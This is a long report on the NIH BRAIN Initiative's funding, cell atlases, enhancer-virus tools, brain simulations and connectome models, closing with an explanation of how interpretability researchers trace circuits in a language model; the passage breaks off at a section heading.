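The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026) puts the proposed NIH increase at $500 million. A bigger NIH budget would make it easier to replace the Cures Act money but would not guarantee that it is replaced. The BRAIN Initiative lost more than half its budget between 2023 and 2025, while the NIH's total hardly changed.

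At the end of November 2026, Congress had still not decided and had frozen spending at the previous year's levels until 11 December. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reported that many Democrats wanted to delay the final decision until the new year, when they would control both chambers.

The White House budget office has proposed rules that would give political appointees more control over how agencies award grants. Congress blocked these rules, but only until the same date, 11 December, and the Senate committee's bill does not appear to extend the block.

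## Which tools and maps the BRAIN Initiative produced

The first priority in the 2014 plan was to identify the brain's cell types and find ways to target each one. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Priority Areas*, the working group thought a complete list was "within reach", along with tools to record, mark and manipulate each type in a living brain. Published work on this priority ranges from gene sequencing to treating mice, so it is a good test of whether the programme's projects built on one another.

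### Sorting cells by the genes they use

Nearly all the cells in a mouse carry the same DNA, but different types of cell use different genes. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA. Researchers can therefore sort cells by counting their RNA:

1. They cut the brain into known regions and separate the tissue into single cells.
2. They put each cell in its own droplet and attach a short tag to its RNA that identifies the droplet.
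3. They sequence all the RNA together and use the tags to work out how active each gene was in each cell.
4. Software groups the cells with similar activity, and each group is a candidate type.

Separating the tissue into individual cells erases the information about where each cell was. To recover this information, researchers take thin slices of another brain, use fluorescent probes to count the RNA of a few hundred informative genes inside each intact cell, and match the cell to the most similar group.

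In 2017 the NIH set up the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network to catalogue brain cell types in mice, monkeys and humans. The NIH planned to spend $250 million on the network over five years, which made it the initiative's largest project at the time (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*). The network started with the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* (Callaway, Dong and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of eleven studies of that area. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) covered the whole mouse brain. The researchers sequenced about 7.0 million cells, roughly 5% of the number in a mouse brain, and kept 4.0 million after quality checks.

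Sten Linnarsson's laboratory in Stockholm and the Allen Institute sampled more than 100 places in three adult human brains, according to the conference report *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*. A successor network has since begun studying human and monkey brains in more depth. It described its first large result in a preprint, *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026). The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement and are affected in Parkinson's disease.

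| Atlas | Year | Cells | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex of mouse, marmoset and human | 2021 | Over 500,000 from the mouse | 116 in the mouse, 94 in the marmoset, 127 in the human; 45 shared by all three |
| Whole mouse brain | 2023 | 4.0 million sequenced, 4.3 million located in slices | 5,322, grouped into 338 subclasses |
| Whole human brain | 2023 | Over 3.3 million | 31 broad groups, with finer types inside them |
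| Basal ganglia of human, macaque and marmoset | 2026 | Over 17.4 million, 16.1 million of them human | One classification for all the species |

The count of 5,322 types is approximate. Yao and colleagues tested their groups by hiding some of the cells' labels and having software assign the cells again. The software got 87% right for a typical type and 98% for the 338 broader subclasses. In the mouse motor cortex, RNA alone gave 90 types of neuron, but only 56 remained when Callaway and colleagues also required the types to match in the chemical marks on their DNA and in how tightly that DNA was packed.

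They also recorded from more than 1,300 mouse neurons before sequencing them, to compare the RNA types with how the neurons fire. Neurons from different subclasses fired differently and had different shapes. Within a subclass, these properties often changed gradually from one type to the next, and few of the finest types were uniform. The broad divisions therefore look like real features of the brain, but the number of fine types depends partly on how the analysts chose to separate them.

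The human atlas is also much sparser than the mouse one. It has about one sequenced cell for every 26,000 neurons in a human brain, and its three donors are too few to show how people differ. The successor network is profiling hundreds of people to study those differences.

### From an atlas to a virus

A list of cell types is much more useful when researchers can target one type without affecting neighbouring cells. For years they did this mainly by breeding genetically modified mice, but the method is slow, and it is impractical in monkeys.

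The newer method uses enhancers, short stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity when certain proteins attach to them. Cell types differ in which of these proteins they contain, so some enhancers work in only one type. A cell keeps most of its DNA tightly packed, but an enhancer in use lies in an open stretch that an enzyme can reach. To find an enhancer specific to one cell type, researchers look for a stretch that is open in that type and closed in the others in the atlas.

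They then put the candidate enhancer into an adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small, harmless virus, together with the gene for a fluorescent protein, and inject it into a mouse. The virus may enter many types of cell, but if the enhancer works, only the intended type glows. The Transmitter's *Expanding set of viral tools targets almost any brain cell type* describes how Allen Institute researchers screened their candidates this way and then tested the best ones, often successfully, in rats and monkeys. Once an enhancer passes these tests, a laboratory can swap the fluorescent protein for one that does something else.

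Hrvatin, Tzeng and colleagues wrote in *A scalable platform for the development of cell-type-specific viral drivers* (2019) that nobody could yet systematically find and test enhancers for each of the many cell types. The network's 2021 paper on the mouse, *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, predicted that its results would "directly enable the design of reagents" for particular cell types. That year the NIH began funding the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access, a project to make such reagents.

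The prediction held up well. In May 2025 the project published eight papers together. *A suite of enhancer AAVs and transgenic mouse lines* (Ben-Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest set of tools. The team used cell classifications from mouse and human cortex to choose enhancers, then made and tested more than 1,000 viruses, which covered most subclasses of cortical cells, and 15 new lines of mice. *An enhancer-AAV toolbox to target and manipulate distinct interneuron subtypes* (Furlanis and colleagues, 2025) presents tools, also developed from single-cell data, mainly for neurons that inhibit their neighbours.

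The whole mouse brain has only 338 subclasses of cell, so many of the thousand viruses must target the same cells, and some work better than others. Furlanis and colleagues tested dozens of enhancers and kept the seven best, according to the review *Regulatory Elements for Gene Therapy of Epilepsy*. In its announcement *Scientists design gene delivery systems for cells in the brain* (2025), the NIH cites "dozens of delivery systems" for key cell types, which is probably a better guide to what a laboratory can rely on.

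### Recording, switching and treating cells

Furlanis and colleagues showed that the same enhancers could deliver either a protein that reveals when a neuron is active or one that lets researchers control the neuron with light. A November 2025 preprint, *Next-generation enhancer AAVs for selective interspecies targeting of midbrain dopaminergic neurons*, did both with neurons that release dopamine. The researchers recorded from these neurons' fibres in mice and let the mice switch them on with light. The same enhancer worked in marmosets. The researchers first had to redesign the virus, because enhancer viruses commonly produce a little of their protein in the wrong cells. After the change, more than 90% of the labelled cells were the intended ones.

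*Neuropixels Opto*, a June 2026 paper on a probe that both records from neurons and shines light on them, is another example. The study inserted DNA for a light-sensitive protein, shared by Edward Boyden's laboratory, into enhancer viruses from the Allen Institute. Scientists at the Allen Institute also tested the resulting viruses, so this is only partly a case of outsiders using a finished tool.

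The clearest medical result so far comes from mice with Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy. Most patients have one faulty copy of SCN1A, a gene for a sodium channel that inhibitory neurons need in order to fire. A working copy does not fit into one AAV, so Allen Institute researchers split it between two viruses and used enhancers that are active only in inhibitory neurons. According to The Transmitter, mice with the condition usually die young, but all the treated mice reached adulthood and had fewer seizures. The study was unpublished when The Transmitter reported it, and results in mice may not carry over to children.

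The viruses have a drawback for basic research too. Andreas Pfenning, a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Transmitter that cells take up different amounts of virus and some take up none. If a virus meant to silence one type of cell reduces a behaviour by only half, other circuits may contribute to that behaviour, or the virus may have missed many of the cells. Altered mice avoid some of this uncertainty, which is why Jonathan Ting, who helped to develop the viruses, wants to use the two methods together.

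### How a prototype reaches other laboratories

A laboratory can do little with a published virus it cannot make, so the NIH gave separate grants for producing and distributing viruses. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access* lists these grants alongside those for inventing new viruses and designing the genes they carry.

NIH's *BRAIN Viral Vector Services and Distribution Core* (2021) records a distribution grant to the University of North Carolina worth $385,639 in 2021. UNC NeuroTools' *BRAIN Initiative Viral Vector Core* advertises made-to-order viruses in about five weeks and stock ones in about two. NIH's *Broadening access with an Armamentarium Vector Core Powered by Inclusive Research Experiences* (2024) describes another grant, which gave the California Institute of Technology $595,379 to set up a virus facility with California State Polytechnic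 University, Pomona, and widen access to the tools. Each of these annual sums was less than a thousandth of the initiative's 2022 budget. Sharing a tool can cost very little compared with inventing it, but it needs dedicated funding because a laboratory earns little credit for filling other people's orders.

Addgene, a non-profit repository, stores the DNA for many of the viruses and sells some ready to inject. The 2025 papers came with standard procedures and user guides. The cell atlas has a tool, MapMyCells, that lets any laboratory upload its own sequencing data and match its cells to the reference types. The initiative also supports training and has drawn in people from outside biology. Mott and colleagues write that in 2016 it funded as many engineers as neuroscientists.

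In a 2026 conference abstract, Addgene warned that these viruses perform differently depending on how a laboratory makes and uses them, and that papers often leave out details needed to repeat an experiment. Addgene has built a website where laboratories can share their test results.

The initiative has had less success in bringing its data together, and its 2025 road map aims to connect its nine archives. The cell atlas network puts gene sequences in one archive, images in another and electrical recordings in a third. To learn both which genes a neuron uses and how it fires, a researcher has to search several archives and check that they use the same names for cells and brain regions. The collection held nearly 12 petabytes in January 2026. Ngai told The Transmitter that it would eventually reach exabytes, or thousands of petabytes, and that making the data compatible was as much of a problem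 as storing it.

### Devices for patients

The initiative also funds research on implants, and adaptive deep brain stimulation is one of the longer-running examples. In ordinary deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, surgeons place electrodes deep in the patient's brain, and a device sends steady pulses that ease movement problems. But symptoms vary during the day, partly with each dose of medicine, so a fixed setting is sometimes too strong or too weak. An adaptive device reads signals from the patient's brain and adjusts the pulses automatically. Mott and colleagues had already cited early work on adaptive stimulation in 2018.

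In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a small trial of adaptive deep brain stimulation in four men with Parkinson's disease. Each man received adaptive stimulation and his usual stimulation at different times, without knowing which was on. Their movement symptoms and quality of life were better with adaptive stimulation. The comparison was well designed, but four people are too few to show how well the method would work for patients in general. A BRAIN Initiative grant supported the trial, and Medtronic made the implants. The initiative deserves credit for helping to test the adaptive version. It deserves only part of the credit for the treatment itself, which also rests on decades of earlier work on ordinary deep brain stimulation, and that part is hard to quantify.

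Weizhe Hong, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, also credits the initiative's resources with leading to implants that restore speech. His remark appears in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*, and he did not say how much of that work the initiative paid for. He was campaigning for a larger budget, so his remark is weaker evidence than a list of each trial's funders would be.

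### Who else paid

The BRAIN Initiative did not create Neuropixels probes or calcium indicators, two other tools that neuroscientists often associate with its era. Neuropixels probes are thin silicon needles that record from hundreds of neurons at once. Four private funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and Wellcome, paid for the first version, which appeared in 2017. Calcium indicators are proteins that glow more brightly when a neuron fires. A Japanese group published the first of the widely used GCaMP family in 2001, and a Howard Hughes laboratory published a much better version in July 2013, a year before the NIH awarded its first BRAIN grants.

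Credit for the cell atlases and viruses is also shared. The Allen Institute, which led the mouse atlas and made most of the new viruses, gets its money mainly from a private fund, according to its announcement *Scientists create next generation of tools in battle against brain disease*. A companion map of the mouse brain, described in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), came from a Howard Hughes laboratory working with the Allen Institute. The NIH lists 20 grants for the eight papers of 2025, including one from the Food and Drug Administration.

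The usual way of labelling tools overstates the initiative's share of the funding. Addgene's *BRAIN Initiative Collection* includes a tool if the scientist who deposited it names the initiative as a supporter or if a related paper mentions an initiative grant. A tool counts the same whether the initiative paid a tenth of its cost or all of it.

Other groups reached similar results by different routes. Encoded Therapeutics, a company in California, built its own virus for Dravet syndrome. *Cell-Selective Adeno-Associated Virus-Mediated SCN1A Gene Regulation Therapy Rescues Mortality and Seizure Phenotypes* (Tanenhaus, Stowe and colleagues, 2022) tested it in mice three years before the Armamentarium papers came out. Because SCN1A is too large, the virus instead delivers a smaller gene whose protein makes the cell's own healthy copy of SCN1A more active. *A Toolkit for Targeted Neuromodulation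 of Striatal Direct Pathway Neurons* (June 2026) used an older Allen atlas and another laboratory's public data on open DNA to pick four candidate enhancers near a single gene. The resulting virus eased movement problems in mice with a form of Parkinson's disease.

These cases show that a determined group could find a good enhancer for one well-studied cell type without the initiative's atlases. Covering most of the cortex, or matching cell types across mice, monkeys and humans, may still have required a large shared project. The Armamentarium papers alone involved about 29 institutions. The initiative probably contributed most through scale and common standards, and less by inventing the basic methods.

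### Set beside the Human Brain Project

By late 2018 the NIH had made more than 500 BRAIN Initiative awards worth nearly $1 billion, or about $2 million each. These figures measure spending. Like the publication and patent counts that were the HBP's main published measures, they do not show how much the programme added.

| | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative (NIH part) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About €61 million a year for ten years, including partners' contributions | About $200 million a year from 2014 to 2018; an average of $506 million a year from 2022 to 2025 |
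| Brain maps | Over 200 areas of the human brain, defined by how cells are packed | Cell types of the mouse brain and, in less detail, the human brain, defined by gene activity |
| Research tools | Simulation software, brain-inspired computers, shared supercomputing | Viruses, altered mice, recording and stimulation devices |
| Data | Just over 1,000 datasets in one catalogue when the project ended | Nearly 12 petabytes in nine archives |
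| A clinical example | Computer models to guide epilepsy surgery; 356 patients recruited | Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease; four patients |
| Published counts | 3,137 publications and 12 granted patents | Over 500 awards by late 2018 |

Few of these rows allow a direct comparison. A dataset may be a single scan or millions of sequenced cells. The epilepsy trial was far larger than the Parkinson's trial, but the two had different aims, and each is only one example from its programme. The two kinds of map also serve different users, such as a neurologist who needs to know which area a spot on a scan belongs to, and someone designing a virus who needs to know which genes the cells in that area use.

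The BRAIN Initiative had more money than the HBP. Its cell census network alone planned to spend $50 million a year, not much less than the HBP's entire annual budget, which covered its atlas, computers and simulations.

Like the HBP, the cell census had to coordinate many laboratories, which Mott and colleagues called "a social neuroscience experiment in itself". But unlike the HBP researchers who built simulations, the census teams had a job they could define and check. They had to sample every region, sort the cells and publish the result. They also used sequencing methods that already worked.

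## Whether maps and recordings led to explanations

The BRAIN Initiative's planners wanted maps and recordings so that neuroscientists could explain how circuits produce behaviour. When they wrote their plan in 2014, a complete map of one animal's wiring had existed for 28 years, but it had explained much less than people might expect.

### A complete map of a worm

Researchers photographed thin slices of the roundworm *C. elegans* with an electron microscope, traced its 302 neurons from slice to slice and published the wiring in 1986. In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) reviewed what neuroscientists had learned from this map and from small circuits such as the one in the crab's stomach.

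The map was useful from the start. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and speeds up after a touch on the tail. Researchers used the map to pick neurons that might be responsible, killed them with a laser and watched how the worms reacted. This showed which neurons sense the touch, pass on the signal and drive the movement. By 2013, researchers had used such experiments to assign roles to more than 60% of the worm's neuron types.

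But nobody could have worked out the touch circuit from the map alone. The neurons that sense touch on the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the response, and it receives just two of the chemical synapses, plus two gap junctions (channels that let current flow directly between cells). At the head, two of 58 connections provide the essential link. A researcher who assumed the most heavily connected neurons mattered most would have chosen the wrong ones. Most early guesses about how signals travel through the worm were also wrong.

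Bargmann and Marder explain why. The map did not show which chemical synapses excite and which inhibit. It also had many parallel routes, so one neuron could contribute to opposite behaviours. For example, one pair of neurons senses a pheromone, and its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone while its gap junctions help attract the worm to it. Neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through the tissue and change how neurons respond for seconds or even hours, partly determine which route controls the worm's behaviour. An electron microscope cannot show which cells these chemicals reach. Neurons also differ in their ion channels, so the same wiring can produce different activity, as it did in the models of the crab circuit.

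Both women helped to write BRAIN 2025, so the BRAIN Initiative's planners knew that a map would not be enough. In their 2013 article, they argued that neuroscientists most needed "new methods that allow our human brains to understand what we find", and that collecting data was a smaller challenge.

### Treating a computer chip as a brain

Konrad Kording had earlier made a similar prediction in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011), that new molecular tools would make interpreting data, rather than obtaining it, the main difficulty. He later helped to test whether neuroscientists' usual methods of interpretation work. This is hard to do on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely.

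Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Transistors are tiny switches, and Jonas and Kording treated each change from off to on as a spike. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

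An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

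They started with the equivalent of destroying one neuron at a time. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

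No transistor on the chip is there for a particular game. Each belongs to something simple, such as an adder, and a game stops if it needs that part while starting up. A neuroscientist who read this result as if it came from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". The list would probably have been different with three other games.

Their other analyses had similar problems:

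- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections. Some groups made sense, such as the transistors that hold a value, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- **Tuning.** Neuroscientists often look for neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel. None of the five they examined had a direct role in setting it.
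- **Rhythms.** The average activity of each part of the chip rose and fell in patterns much like brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** They tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. This correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the effect of the accumulator on the registers.
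- **Activity of the whole chip.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but that did not explain how the chip processes information.

More data would not have helped much. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, which is more than any neuroscientist has had for a brain. They concluded that the methods found real structure but fell far short of an engineer's explanation. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, compares its field to the chip study because researchers can describe cells in great detail but often cannot explain how the cells' genes control one another. The BRAIN Initiative's cell atlases have the same limitation.

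### How far the comparison with a chip holds

Jonas and Kording acknowledge the obvious objection that brains and chips are very different. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, work in parallel and typically have thousands of times as many inputs. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and predictable and researchers can change any part of it.

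The brain does have one advantage over the 6502 as a subject for these experiments. The chip can run any program, and the code in memory makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall. Jonas and Kording left that code alone. An animal's ability to escape or feed depends much more on its wiring. This may be why researchers learned so much about the worm's response to touch by killing neurons, while Jonas and Kording learned so little about a game by disabling transistors. The worm researchers also studied one simple response at a time. Jonas and Kording thought their experiment would have been more useful if the chip had repeated a single operation.

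Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that even a full recording of someone playing a game would not have revealed how the chip works, because the researchers had no hypothesis about what it was doing. An engineer copying the machine would start with how the objects in the game move, when the score changes and what the joystick does. She would then ask what the chip has to compute before looking for the parts that compute it.

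Their best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for the brain to use this delay:

1. Signals from the two ears travel towards each other along fibres of different lengths.
2. Each neuron in a row receives one fibre from each ear and fires only if both signals arrive together.
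3. If the sound reaches the left ear first, the signals meet at a neuron with a longer path from the left ear.
4. The position of the active neuron therefore gives the direction of the sound.

Researchers later found such delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised them without Jeffress's theory. They are probably right, but their example also shows the limits of starting with behaviour. Gerbils solve the same problem differently, and researchers had to measure the gerbils' brains to discover this.

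Krakauer and colleagues object to treating an intervention as an explanation, not to new tools. If switching off a circuit stops a behaviour, researchers often write that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the behaviour, which only repeats the result in other words.

### What researchers could predict from a fly's wiring

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The BRAIN Initiative helped pay for it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used a slightly earlier version of the connectome, with 127,400 neurons, to simulate the whole brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

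Their model neurons were very simple. Each has a single voltage, v, which follows two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

- V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The neuron fires when v reaches −45, and v then returns to −52.
- g is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if it is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory.
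- T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. They set how quickly the voltage and the input fade.

With these values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Usually several spikes have to arrive close together.

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same equations and ignored its shape. The 0.275 was the only number they chose themselves, and they took the rest from earlier work. Markram's team had done nearly the opposite in their 2015 rat model. Researchers had already measured the fly's wiring and used software to predict whether each neuron excites or inhibits others.

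The team first studied feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When the team switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, that neuron fired in only one run out of 100, so the correct behaviour depended on the measured wiring.

They tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. Many of these predictions were tested in one large experiment, which used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis. Ten of them did, as did four others that the model had missed. Since only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time, so the ten correct positive predictions are more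 impressive than the overall 91%. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

Some of the model's predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

The model also helped to explain a puzzle about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. Shiu and colleagues found three other neurons, probably inhibitory, that the second group also excites and that connect to the same grooming neuron. When they silenced these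 three in the model, the second group activated the grooming neuron. They had not yet tested this in flies, but it is a specific explanation of why synapse counts can mislead, and the worm's map alone could not provide one.

The model failed in ways one would expect from Bargmann and Marder's article. An inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model missed this because its neurons do not fire until something excites them, so the second inhibitory neuron was already silent. The model also got a neuron called Usnea wrong. Blocking a gene that Usnea needs to make certain neuromodulators had the same effect as silencing the neuron, so Usnea probably sends signals that the connectome does not include.

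Researchers have also measured how activity spreads through the worm by activating one neuron at a time and imaging the others, which the Simons Foundation (2022) describes as measuring "causal connectivity". According to Shiu and colleagues, the worm's wiring alone predicts these measurements poorly. Their fly model may have been more successful partly because they chose short, well-studied reflexes and mostly asked whether a neuron would fire, rather than how strongly. They did not expect the model's exact firing rates to be right.

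Srinivas Turaga's group built a network with the connections of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained its unknown values until it could detect motion in videos. Turaga reports in *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system* that the network's predictions agreed with recordings from 26 studies, though the group had not trained it on those recordings. This is good evidence for Krakauer and colleagues' argument, because knowing the circuit's function helped the group fill in values missing from the map.

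### Predicting a mouse's visual cortex

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, only about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain. The consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the same tissue and traced its wiring with an electron microscope. The map includes more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Much of the money came from the US intelligence agencies' research arm, which took part in the wider BRAIN Initiative.

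Members of the consortium also trained an artificial neural network on recordings from mice watching videos. Serre and Pavlick write in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) that the network predicts responses accurately even for new kinds of image and new mice. Its internal values also contain information about the neurons' types, shapes and connections, so it learned more than a list of responses. But Serre and Pavlick do not think it has revealed how the cortex computes.

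A model can predict accurately even if the theory behind it is wrong. Ptolemy predicted the movements of the planets with circles upon circles, although his theory of the solar system was false. Serre and Pavlick also describe a recent experiment in which AI models trained on simulated orbits predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks. The models had probably not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all their training data. The models of the crab circuit had the same problem.

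Accurate predictions are still valuable. Serre and Pavlick suggest that they could help doctors adjust brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where a device may work without anyone knowing exactly why. Researchers could also test thousands of images on a good model and then show the most promising ones to a mouse. But Serre and Pavlick warn that researchers who stop at prediction risk replacing one black box with another. To explain the cortex, they would still have to work out what the model computes and check that real neurons compute it the same way.

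The fly simulation comes closer to an explanation, at least for feeding and grooming. Each simulated neuron represents a particular cell, so a researcher can trace a prediction to specific connections and test it by switching the connected cells on or off. These tests also required tools for controlling single cell types, which fly researchers spent decades developing. The BRAIN Initiative's enhancer viruses are beginning to make similar experiments possible in mammals.

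### Was simulation wrong, or too early?

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had 26 billion synapses across 86 regions and about 9 million neurons, some 290 times as many neurons as Markram's 2015 model. Simulating one second of activity took about half a minute. Nobody had mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team built the wiring from data on cell types and on the connections between regions.

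| | Rat cortex (2015) | Fly brain (2024) | Mouse visual cortex (2025) | Whole mouse cortex (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Detailed simulation | Simple simulation | Trained neural network | Detailed simulation |
| Connections between cells | Mostly inferred | Measured | Not copied from the brain | Mostly inferred |
| Main result | Predicted how calcium affects bursts of firing | 91% of 164 predictions held | Accurate predictions for new images and new mice | Ran at the scale of a whole cortex |

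The Fugaku simulation shows that computers can now run a detailed model of a mouse's cortex, but not that the model behaves like a real cortex.

The fly results support much of what both sides said in 2014. Simulating a whole brain from data about its parts can work, since it has produced correct predictions that nobody had made before. But this happened after researchers had measured the wiring, which the critics had said was necessary. Shiu and colleagues also began with specific questions, such as which neurons a fly needs in order to feed. Their results are harder to reconcile with the HBP's original emphasis on cellular detail, because their model left out nearly all of that detail and most of its predictions were still correct.

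Dayan's 2014 description of a larger human brain simulation as "radically premature" therefore seems fairer than the view that simulation could never work. But success in a fly does not guarantee success in a mammal. Cortical neurons fire even without an obvious stimulus, so a model in which every cell starts silent would probably do badly there. Cortical synapses also change with experience, and most of what the cortex does is much harder to define than extending a proboscis.

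In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) considered whether detailed brain simulations could help make AI safer, and judged that relying on them alone would probably take many years and be very inefficient. Co-author Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute worked on the Fugaku simulation a year later.

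## How interpretability research is organised and paid for

An interpretability research programme would mostly pay for researchers, computing time and access to the internals of capable models. Unlike the BRAIN Initiative, it would need few new measuring instruments, because researchers can already record the numbers inside a model. Its cost would depend mainly on how they try to explain those numbers.

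### From a prompt to a tested explanation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer changes them, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular text are called its activations.

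In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

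The simplest way to look for Texas in the activations is to compare two prompts. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about Texas, then on the same sentence about another state, and subtracts the activations at one layer:

v = h(Texas) − h(other state)

For any new prompt with activations h, the product v · h is large when h points in the same direction as v. This takes little compute, but the researcher has to suspect beforehand that Texas is involved, and v also includes anything else that differs between the two sentences.

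To find concepts nobody has thought of, researchers break the activations down into features. They can't just read off the model's individual units, or neurons, because most of these respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. With two neurons, for example, a model can give three concepts separate directions 120 degrees apart, as long as the three seldom occur together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this sharing:

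f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

Here f is a list of features, usually much longer than h, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. ĥ is the network's attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label such as "Texas".

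Lindsey and colleagues used a related network with 30 million features. It learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, so its features can stand in for the neurons in a calculation. They traced the circuit behind "Austin" in four steps, using a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They replaced the neurons with features for this one prompt and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
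2. They copied the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and treated them as fixed.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated others that push the model to name a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The model reached the answer partly through these steps and partly through a direct association.

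The graph describes the replacement features, so the team still had to test it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than Jonas and Kording got by disabling transistors, because the team could predict from the graph how the answer would change, not just that it would change.

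The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are successes. Even these cases explain only a small part of what the model does. The graphs don't explain the attention patterns, and the team set up some of the tests on intermediate features in a way that guaranteed agreement with the graph. The team therefore relies most on changes in the model's answers.

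### A cheaper way to read a model

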